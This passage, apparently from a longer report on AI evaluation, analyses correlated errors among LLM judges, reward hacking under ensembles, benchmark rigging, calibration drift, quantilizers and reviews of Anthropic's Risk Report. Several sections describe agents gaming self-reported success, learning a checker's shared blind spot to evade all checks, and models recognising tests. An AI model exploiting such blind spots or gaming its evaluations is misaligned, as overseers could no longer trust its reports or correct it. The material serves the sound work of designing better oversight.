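To show that SAGE tracks more than consistency, Feng and colleagues compared its results for thirteen judges with two benchmarks that use human labels, and found rank correlations of about 0.80 and 0.89. They had built SAGE because they distrusted human labels, but noisy labels can still be good enough to rank thirteen judges. A bigger limitation is that these judges had not been selected for their SAGE scores. If developers trained judges to be consistent, some might learn a simple rule, such as preferring longer answers, and the correlation could be much lower.

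### Multiplying the miss rates

If several checks really are independent, they are powerful together. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, a November 2026 paper on personal AI agents that report their own success, gives a bound for this case. Suppose $K$ checks examine every claim of success, and one alarm is enough to reject a claim. If check $k$ catches a false claim with probability $s_k$, independently of the others, the rate of successful gaming is at most

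$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-s_k)$$

If the checks fail independently, the share of false claims that pass all of them is the product of the checks' miss rates, the same formula that Wimsatt used for parallel routes. Four checks that each catch only half of all false claims, and so are far from a gold standard, together let through 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent.

Now suppose the checks share a blind spot that covers a fifth of false claims. Each check still catches half of all false claims, so it catches 62.5 percent of those outside the blind spot and misses 37.5 percent. The share that escapes all four checks is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375⁴, or about 22 percent.

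| Number of checks | False claims that escape, independent checks | False claims that escape, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 20% |

Adding more checks never brings the last column below 20 percent. The developer can't see the difference between the columns by testing the checks one at a time, because each check has the same miss rate in both.

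Even these figures rely on false claims arising independently of the checks. An agent that learns where the blind spot is can make all its false claims there and escape detection every time. Su treats the detection rates as fixed and leaves the agent's adaptation for future work. That adaptation matters most for the regress argument because it is how a standard decays.

The bound also limits only the chance that a false claim escapes, not the share of accepted claims that are false. If 900 of 1,000 claims are false, four independent checks let about 56 of those through along with the 100 true ones, so 36 percent of the accepted claims are false. Rejecting a claim whenever any one check flags it can also discard a lot of good work. Four independent checks that each wrongly reject 10 percent of good work would together reject 34 percent of it.

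### How many independent judges a panel contains

Several studies in 2026 measured how far AI judges fall short of independence. They use a formula from survey statistics. If $n$ judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their verdicts reduces random error as much as averaging this number of independent judges would:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

As $n$ grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. An unlimited panel whose errors correlate at 0.5 is worth two independent judges.

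In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral toward another. A hundred people had labeled each item, and Kohli treated their majority as correct. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The models' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of this gap. But Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that the majority of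 annotators did not choose.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for products sold online, 21 combinations of models and instructions were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

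| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven model families, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models, two sets of instructions | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Choosing judges from different companies adds less independent evidence than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between models from Google alone. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, partly because weak judges make so many more mistakes. Mixing strong and weak judges therefore added the most independent evidence, but it did not always produce the best verdicts. On the same comparisons,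 the majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time with the mixed panel and 93.3 percent with a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok.

A low average correlation can also hide a shared blind spot. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on 3.3 percent of the questions in one set, compared with the 0.1 percent or so predicted from the average correlation between pairs of models. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have been right on those questions. This error floor is much lower than the 20 percent in the example above, but that is before anyone trains a model to find the blind spot. The estimate also rests on only 16 questions, and mistakes in the answer key would look the same as shared errors.

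Panels can still be useful. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members. But developers will greatly overestimate how much evidence a panel's agreement provides if they go by the number of judges.

### What averaging leaves for a search to exploit

Reward model ensembles apply the same idea during training by scoring each response with several reward models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues found that ensembles often reduce overoptimization, and Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward model training than when the differences came only from that training. Language models could still exploit faults that all the members shared.

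As with the two gold models, averaging cannot remove an error that every judge shares. Afrin and Shihab show that averaging over $J$ judges reduces only the variance of their individual errors, dividing it by $J$. Suppose the medical company scores its 100 drafts with judges whose errors correlate at 0.5. The chosen draft has an average quality of 1.77 with one judge, 2.01 with ten, and only 2.05 with an unlimited number.

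Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can discover the shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge gives an extra point to long answers, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were one point better. Adding more judges of the same kind, or analyzing their disagreements more cleverly, cannot separate these two possibilities. The developer needs an outside measure, such as physicians' verdicts. But that measure has errors too, and Afrin and Shihab show that its random error looks just like an error shared by all the judges. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve this problem, and they suggest pairing measures that work very differently, such as an exact program and a separate judge. The developer then needs only two independent measures on a sample of answers, instead of a panel of independent judges.

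### Whether the combining rule is just another proxy

A developer who uses several standards must still make a single decision when choosing one model or response over another. If the developer averages five scores, for example, the average is itself a score. A critic can therefore object that combining standards builds a new proxy out of old ones, and that the new proxy, like any other, will become less reliable as developers select for high scores on it.

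The critic is right that the combined score is a proxy. Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to an average of rewards as much as to a single reward. But a combined proxy may have much smaller errors than its parts and, depending on the rule used to combine them, may be much harder to game.

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, measured this for rankings that combine many tests. They treat each test as a voter and each model as a candidate, so that training a model on a test is like bribing a voter. For each model in a ranking, they calculated the smallest number of tests its developer would have to train on to put it first. The medians were:

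| Benchmark | Average score | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks and 4,507 models | 13 tasks | 22 tasks |
| MMLU, 57 subjects and 22 models | 16 subjects | 44.5 subjects |

A model's win rate on a task is the share of other models it beats. Suppose the leader beats 95 percent of its rivals on an average task, and a middling model beats 50 percent. Coming first on a task raises the middling model's win rate on that task by only 50 percentage points, so it has to come first on 22 of 24 tasks to match the leader's average. When models are ranked by average score instead, a very large gain on a few tasks can make up for mediocre results on the rest. Ranking by median score or by head-to-head task wins was about as easy to rig as ranking by average score, requiring a median of 12 tasks to be rigged on BIG-Bench Hard.

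This shows that the combining rule can make gaming take far more effort, but not that it makes gaming impractical. A company that trains on large parts of the internet may take in all 24 tasks at once, much as ERNIE's leaks covered many kinds of test. A model already in second place needs far fewer tasks than the median model. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under the win-rate rule, finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is computationally hard in the worst case, but a developer willing to train on all of them doesn't need to find it.

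A more cautious rule is to judge each policy by the least favorable standard that remains plausible. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, do this with an infinite set of standards. They start from a proxy and a reference policy, and consider every reward that has a given correlation $r$ with the proxy on the reference policy's behavior. They then train a new policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these rewards. If all rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the true reward must rise by at least

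$$r\,P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D - P^2}$$

where $P$ is the gain in the proxy, and $D$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. Suppose $r$ is 0.9 and the proxy has risen by 1. If $D$ is 2, the true reward has risen by at least 0.46. If the policy had to move further for the same gain, so that $D$ is 5, the guarantee falls to 0.03. With a correlation of 0.5, there is no guarantee of improvement in either case.

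In five simulated environments, this method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that only penalized departures from the reference policy. That is expected, since it was trained for the worst case, but it also had higher average rewards across a wide range of correlations. The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set, so someone has to estimate $r$ using yet another standard. It also fails if the new policy does things the reference policy never does, because the correlation gives no information about those. The method resembles Steiner's advice to do tolerably well on many interpretations of human values, and it likewise leaves open which interpretations to include.

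Pessimism does not always help in practice. In a study by Wang, Du and colleagues, judges rated a model trained on the lower of two proxy scores worse than a model trained on one proxy.

### Withholding, rotating and heeding disagreement

A developer can leave some standards out of the combining rule. Su recommends verifying the outcomes of some tasks without ever using them to decide what the agent receives, so that they can reveal overfitting. In the two-standard example, withholding the physicians' scores reduced the average quality of the chosen draft from 2.05 to 1.77, but it let the company tell how good its drafts really were, provided that the physicians did not share the crowd's errors. Sahoo and Shenk kept their warning score out of training, but it still failed because, like the proxy, it depended on length. A withheld standard also comes under selection pressure once a developer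 starts changing the model in response to its results.

Developers can also rotate standards, so that no single one is the target for long. If each training step uses one of four standards at random, the average reward for a response is the mean of its four scores. Over a long training run, the model is then optimizing the same average as before, and it can exploit the same shared errors. Rotation helps more if the developer replaces old standards with ones that no model has trained on. That requires a steady supply of standards with new kinds of error, which fresh questions from the same source do not provide.

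Random choice helps in a different way when checks carry penalties. Su's design audits claims at random, on the grounds that predictable audits are no better than none. This keeps an agent from behaving well only when it expects an audit, but it doesn't address claims that would pass an audit anyway.

The remaining proposal is to treat disagreement between standards as a warning instead of averaging it away. For two random drafts from the medical company, the crowd's scores put them in the wrong order 25 percent of the time. If the physicians' errors are independent of the crowd's, the two groups agree on two-thirds of such pairs and are wrong about only 12.5 percent of those. On the other third, each group is equally likely to be right, so further review is most useful there. If their errors correlate at 0.5, they agree more often, on 77 percent of pairs, but their agreement is less reliable,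 because they are wrong about 17.5 percent of those pairs.

Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's expert testers and its A/B test gave conflicting results of this kind. If the company had investigated the conflict, it might have found the sycophancy before release, but investigating every such conflict would slow down releases.

Disagreement between standards is a poor guide to their errors when the standards are too alike. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and choosing new training examples by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. High disagreement may also be harmless, since errors largely cancel in an average. The dangerous responses are those that every standard wrongly scores highly, and they produce no disagreement. A developer who reviews disagreements should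 therefore also review a random sample of responses on which all the standards agree, using a method that none of the standards uses.

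## Claiming limited confidence instead of certainty

Several standards may still share an error, and no developer can prove that they don't. But a developer rarely needs certainty to decide whether to release a model. It may be enough to know that between 77 and 93 percent of an assistant's answers are good, and that this will remain true until somebody trains the assistant further. Bounded confidence means that a claim holds within stated error limits and up to a stated amount of selection. Developers can support such claims by limiting a standard's errors, what people learn from it, or how hard a system searches for high scores.

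### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Suppose the medical company's AI judge passes 80 percent of the assistant's answers. Physicians label a sample of those answers as good or bad. From their labels, the company concludes that the judge passes between 85 and 95 percent of good answers, and wrongly passes between 10 and 30 percent of bad ones. Let $g$ be the share of answers that are good, $t$ the share of good answers that pass, and $f$ the share of bad answers that pass. The overall pass rate $p$ is then

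$$p = g\,t + (1-g)\,f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \frac{p-f}{t-f}$$

The lowest value of $g$ comes from the highest values of $t$ and $f$, and is 0.50/0.65, or 77 percent. The highest is 0.70/0.75, or 93 percent. Although the judge makes many mistakes and the company knows only roughly how often, the company can still say that at least three-quarters of the answers are good by the physicians' standard.

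Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn this correction into a test for certifying a model. Suppose the company will certify the assistant only if fewer than 25 percent of its answers are bad, and accepts a 5 percent risk of certifying an assistant that misses this target. Its judge flags 80 percent of bad answers and 10 percent of good ones, so it would flag 27.5 percent of all answers from an assistant with exactly 25 percent bad answers. If the company knew the judge's rates exactly and the judge graded 10,000 answers, it could certify any assistant with fewer than 26.8 percent flagged. If it had estimated the rates from physicians' labels on 50 bad answers and 150 good ones, the test would account for the added uncertainty by lowering the threshold to 23.6 percent.

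An assistant at the lower threshold would have about 19.5 percent bad answers. Without the judge, an ordinary statistical test on the physicians' 200 labels would certify an assistant with fewer than about 20 percent bad answers, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts gain the company nothing. With a judge that flagged 95 percent of bad answers and 5 percent of good ones, the limit would rise to about 22 percent. Feng and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be before its verdicts help, and found that practical methods fall well short of what a developer could do if it knew the judge's error rates exactly.

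Part of the waste comes from using the physicians' labels, which are also direct evidence about the assistant, only to calibrate the judge. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the share of bad answers and the judge's error rates together, keeping each error rate within a range the labels make plausible. For example, if the judge caught 17 of 20 bad answers, they assume its true detection rate is between about 72 and 91 percent. This reduced the mean squared error of the estimates by up to about 9 percent. A version that treats answers separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30 percent, and the gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

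Shen and colleagues accept some bias to reduce random error, so they designed these narrow ranges to contain the true rate only 75 percent of the time. That is sensible for an estimate, but a company making a safety claim would want wider ranges.

### How a calibration expires

Both methods assume that the answers the physicians labeled come from the same model as the answers that only the judge has graded. Suppose the company trains its assistant to pass the judge, and the assistant learns to write bad answers that pass 60 percent of the time. If the unchanged judge still passes 80 percent of all answers, the share of good ones could now be as low as 0.20/0.35, or 57 percent. The company's claim of at least 77 percent was correct for the old assistant but may be badly wrong for the new one.

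An expired calibration can also make the assistant seem to have improved when it hasn't. Suppose $t$ is 90 percent and $f$ is 20 percent, so a pass rate of 80 percent means 86 percent of answers are good. If training leaves that share unchanged but raises $f$ to 60 percent, the pass rate rises to 86 percent. Using the old error rates, the company would calculate that 94 percent of answers are now good.

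The company can find this out without a perfect standard. If physicians label 200 fresh answers, about 29 will be bad. Under the old calibration, the judge should pass at most about 9 of those bad answers, but it now passes about 17, which is too many to be explained by chance. The company can then recalibrate and make a new claim. Frequent checks help, as with the audits in the simulations, because the old figures may mislead the company until it collects new labels.

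### The Ladder

Fresh labels cost money, so a company will want to use the same ones to compare many versions of a model. The danger is that it learns the accidents of those labels from the scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that limits how much anyone can learn this way. It works as follows:

1. An entrant submits predictions, and the organizer calculates their error rate on a test set with hidden labels.
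2. If that error rate beats the best one displayed so far by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard displays the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise it displays the previous best again.

Suppose the step is one percentage point and the leaderboard displays an error rate of 20 percent. A submission with an error rate of 19.5 percent leaves the display unchanged, while one with 18.7 percent changes it to 19 percent.

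On an ordinary leaderboard, an entrant could submit 1,000 lists of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, keep the lists that score above 50 percent, and combine them by majority vote. The combined list would score about 57 percent, though the entrant knows nothing about the questions and would get 50 percent on new ones. On a Ladder with a step of two points, the entrant would almost certainly see the same score all 1,000 times, since luck hardly ever moves a random list's score that far, and so couldn't tell which lists to keep.

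The proof that the Ladder works rests on how little it reveals. With a step of one point, the display can improve only about 100 times, and each time it takes one of about 100 values. A short message could therefore record everything the entrant ever learns, and a short message can lead to only a limited number of different submissions. A large enough test set measures all of them accurately at once. With $n$ test items and $k$ submissions, and the best choice of step, the error in the displayed score is at most on the order of

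$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

For 10,000 items, this is about 0.12 after a thousand submissions and 0.13 after a million, leaving constants aside. An error of 12 percentage points would make most leaderboards useless, so the slow growth matters more than the absolute figure. On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of $k$, so a thousand times as many submissions can make it about 32 times as large. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can do better than an error on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, which is about 0.03 to 0.04 in the same example. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition, where entrants had overfitted little, the Ladder's rankings were very close to the ordinary ones.

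The Ladder gets this result by guaranteeing only that the best score so far is accurate, not that every score is. Other researchers had shown that no efficient method can score every submission accurately once there are more than roughly $n^2$ of them, if entrants use earlier scores to choose each one. The Ladder's guarantee may also depend on rules outside the mathematics. If each team has its own Ladder, for example, a team with several accounts can learn more than the guarantee allows for. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place in the ranking instead.

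None of this narrows the validity gap, because the "true" error in the proof is the error on unlimited data labeled by the same source. The algorithm also limits only what entrants learn from scores, so it does not protect against test labels leaking into a model's training data.

### Quantilizers

A third approach limits the search for high scores. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces Jessica Taylor's proposal for AI systems whose goals leave something out. Taylor's example is a system that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, even if it causes a crash.

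Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, begins with a base distribution of actions, such as those a human trader might take. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so

$$\text{expected harm} \le \frac{\text{expected harm under the base distribution}}{q}$$

If one ordinary action in 100,000 would cause a crash, a quantilizer with $q$ at 1 percent causes a crash in at most one action in 1,000. This holds even if the proxy gives crashes its highest score, which would lead a system that maximized the proxy to cause a crash every time.

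The medical company's drafts show what the limit costs, again with the crowd's errors independent of quality.

| Share of drafts to pick from | Average quality | Largest possible increase in a rare harm |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | None |
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 10 times |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 100 times |
| Top 0.01% | 2.80 | 10,000 times |

Going from the top 1 percent to the top 0.01 percent improves quality by about half but makes the worst case a hundred times worse. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because it never makes a draft more than n times as likely as it would be in a single sample. So the company was already bounding its risk when it chose the best of 100 drafts.

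The guarantee depends on the base distribution. According to *When to use quantilization*, the original theorem covers cases where whatever the proxy omits can only be harmful. It also requires that the people the system imitates rarely cause such harms. People specifying a goal may forget to mention some possible failures, but they should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If physicians gave dangerous advice in one answer out of 50, the bound at 1 percent would allow twice as many dangerous answers as there are answers, so it would guarantee nothing.

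Long tasks also weaken it, because a system that picks from the top 10 percent at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of steps ten billion times as likely as before. Developers would have to apply the limit to whole plans, but then the system would find few plans much better than a person's. If only one plan in a billion solves a problem, a quantilizer with $q$ at 1 percent picks it with a probability of at most one in ten million. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people already do fairly well and are a poor fit for tasks that nobody can do.

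### Whether an agent must search for extremes

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the problem of extreme scores comes largely from an unrealistic picture of how agents choose. The standard example in the discussion of Turner's post *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* is an AI system that should make diamonds. In one design, a grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce, and an agent looks for the plan with the highest grade. If the agent searches every possible plan, it will find one that fools the grader. Turner would rather have an agent that wants diamonds, because it would use its estimates to get them and have no reason to look for plans that make the estimates wrong.

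A commenter explains the difference by what each agent considers. The first considers what would happen if it carried out a given plan, but not what would happen if it used a given method of finding plans. An agent that considered its method would realize that searching through every plan and taking the top-rated one leads to a plan that it overrates, and would choose another method. Turner points out that people consider perhaps three plans at a time and spend most of their effort deciding what is worth thinking about.

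Critics in the same discussion doubt that this removes the danger. They say that an agent still has to choose among the plans it considers, and that people who consider very few plans still fall for scams and join cults. Turner answers that other people have usually designed those traps, and that what matters is how large the remaining risk is. One critic replies that many destructive ideologies began with people sincerely trying to answer hard questions, and that an AI system as capable as a whole society may have to search through as many ideas as a society does. Another objects that the advice amounts to not building systems that search for high-scoring plans, which doesn't help if planning turns out to be useful. Turner says that agents can plan without making a high evaluation their goal.

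Turner is right that a flawed evaluation does not automatically lead an agent to the worst plan that would pass it. The danger depends on how the agent searches for plans. But this argument concerns the agent's own search, and training can still reinforce behavior that exploits a reward model's errors, even if the agent never looked for them. The developer also needs some standard to tell an agent that wants diamonds from one that wants high grades, since both may behave the same way in ordinary cases.

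### Forecasting how far selection can go

A company could set these limits more sensibly if it knew in advance how much selection would make its proxy unreliable. Two papers from October 2026 try to forecast this from a sample of labeled outputs.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use items that several people have rated. They show that if selection gradually favors items with higher proxy scores, the average human rating rises by approximately

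$$A\sqrt{K} + BK$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence from the original distribution. $A$ measures how closely human ratings follow the proxy, and $B$ is a correction that is negative if the gains are starting to level off. The formula has the same shape as the one that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n results in their simulations. But they needed a gold model and had to carry out the optimization first, whereas Choi and colleagues estimate both constants beforehand from ratings by people.

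The researchers tested the forecasts on summaries, translations and stories, using 30 percent of the items to estimate the constants and the rest to check them. At a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, the typical error was between 4 and 17 percent of the average gain. That accuracy is impressive, but 0.10 nats is very gentle selection, since keeping the better of two responses already comes to about 0.19 nats. The test also involved no new outputs, because the researchers only gave more weight to existing items with high scores.

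In an experiment that used another reward model in place of human ratings, training a small language model produced a gain of 0.021, about half of what the same KL divergence would ideally have brought. The average forecast error was 0.017, nearly as large as the gain.

A developer also can't use the formula to find where ratings will stop rising. If $A$ is 1 and $B$ is −1, the forecast gain at 0.10 nats is 0.22, and extrapolating puts the peak at 0.25 nats. Choi and colleagues warn against inferring a peak from a negative $B$, because the approximation holds only for small changes. They recommend staying within the range the developer has checked.

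In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) look for the point where best-of-n sampling begins to cause harm. With 64 responses, the selected response scores in the reward model's top 1 percent nearly half the time. A reward model that goes wrong only in that top 1 percent can therefore be very accurate on average and still choose badly. The researchers check whether the highest-scoring responses are correct less often than responses in general. If so, they use half of the labeled data to set a cap on n and the other half to test whether the cap helps.

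They applied this to 13 reward models and five tasks from the PPE benchmark, with 32 responses per prompt. Six of the 65 combinations had the problem, all in code generation. One reward model did best with two responses and got worse as more were added. Three others did worse than a random choice whenever they had more than one response to choose from, and with 32 the programs they chose were correct 8 to 17 percentage points less often. Caps improved accuracy by an average of 9 points in the six bad cases and by less than 1 point across all 65. Developers may not need a special test to identify the cases where a cap would help, because the ordinary measure of how well a reward model ranks responses worked about as well.

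The cap lets a developer make a claim with a stated limit, such as "safe to use with up to 32 responses". Gui and colleagues prove that no set of responses can support a claim about an n larger than the set. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to a kind of nonsense that appears once in 10,000 responses. It would pick nonsense about 0.3 percent of the time when choosing from 32 responses, and 63 percent of the time when choosing from 10,000. A company that tested only with 32 would have almost no warning of what happens with 10,000.

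### Whether the regress returns through the calibration set

All of these bounds depend on something the developer assumes is correct. The bounds from Feng and colleagues and from Shen and colleagues assume that human labels are correct, the Ladder's bound assumes the same of its test labels, and a quantilizer's bound needs an estimate of how often ordinary actions cause harm. A critic can say that this only moves the gold standard to the calibration set, where the regress argument applies again.

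The critic is right that a bound can't be better than its calibration set, but the bound can be widened to allow for errors in that set. Suppose the physicians' labels are wrong about at most 5 percent of the assistant's answers. Then the share of answers physicians would call good is within 5 percentage points of the share that really are good. The company's calculation estimates the first share, so to cover the second, its range of 77 to 93 percent has to widen to 72 to 98 percent. If the company thinks the error rate could be 6 percent, the range widens by another point at each end. Someone who doubts the claim can dispute the error rate without restarting the whole argument.

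Decay also weakens from one level to the next if the standards' errors differ enough. Among the 100 drafts, the crowd's scores overstated quality by 1.77, and the physicians' scores overstated it by half as much when their errors correlated with the crowd's at 0.5. A third standard whose errors correlated with the crowd's at 0.25 would overstate quality by 0.44. If its errors were identical to the crowd's, it would overstate quality by the full 1.77, and adding it would do nothing to limit the regress.

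Developers also apply less selection at the higher levels. The company may score millions of answers with its reward model during training, but use the physicians' labels only to choose among six versions of the judge. Suppose all six have a true agreement rate with physicians of 85 percent, and the company compares them on 200 labels. The winner's measured agreement will be about 3 points too high on average. If the company then asks a panel of specialists whether the physicians' instructions need changing, and acts on the answer once, it has hardly selected on the panel's verdicts. Premise 4 of the regress argument is still true, since acting on each comparison puts some pressure on the next standard. But the number of decisions can fall from millions to a handful, which reduces the damage.

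The first of this reply's two weak points is the 5 percent figure, which the company can check only against a better standard than its physicians. Where no such standard exists, as with a disease that no physician understands well, the figure is a guess, and the company should say so. The problem is worse if the available standards share a blind spot, because checking the guess against them will confirm it even when it is wrong.

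Second, calibration may not carry over to new conditions. Choi and colleagues separate the error caused by having too few labels from the error caused by differences between the labeled items and the ones a developer cares about. More labels reduce only the first kind. A company that calibrates on ordinary questions and then releases its assistant during an epidemic could have a million labels and still be wrong. Bounded confidence therefore depends on someone noticing when conditions have changed.

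### A qualified verdict on Anthropic's models

Safety assessments of whole models also make limited claims, though usually in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely in the models it covers. Anthropic gives four arguments for this conclusion and judges that each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely." Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they would fail for different reasons. But the report acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, which could undermine several arguments at once.

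Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. But they judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

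So they accepted the conclusion but did not accept that the evidence offered for it was good enough. They also disclosed the limits of their own check. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risks of AI systems automating AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A yes-or-no answer would lose that distinction.

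A verdict of "low" is harder to check afterward than a figure such as 77 percent. But October's verdict includes a reason, which we can use to tell when the verdict will no longer apply. If the risk was low mainly because the models could not do enough damage, we can infer little from the same evidence about more capable models, even if their developer trains and monitors them in the same way.
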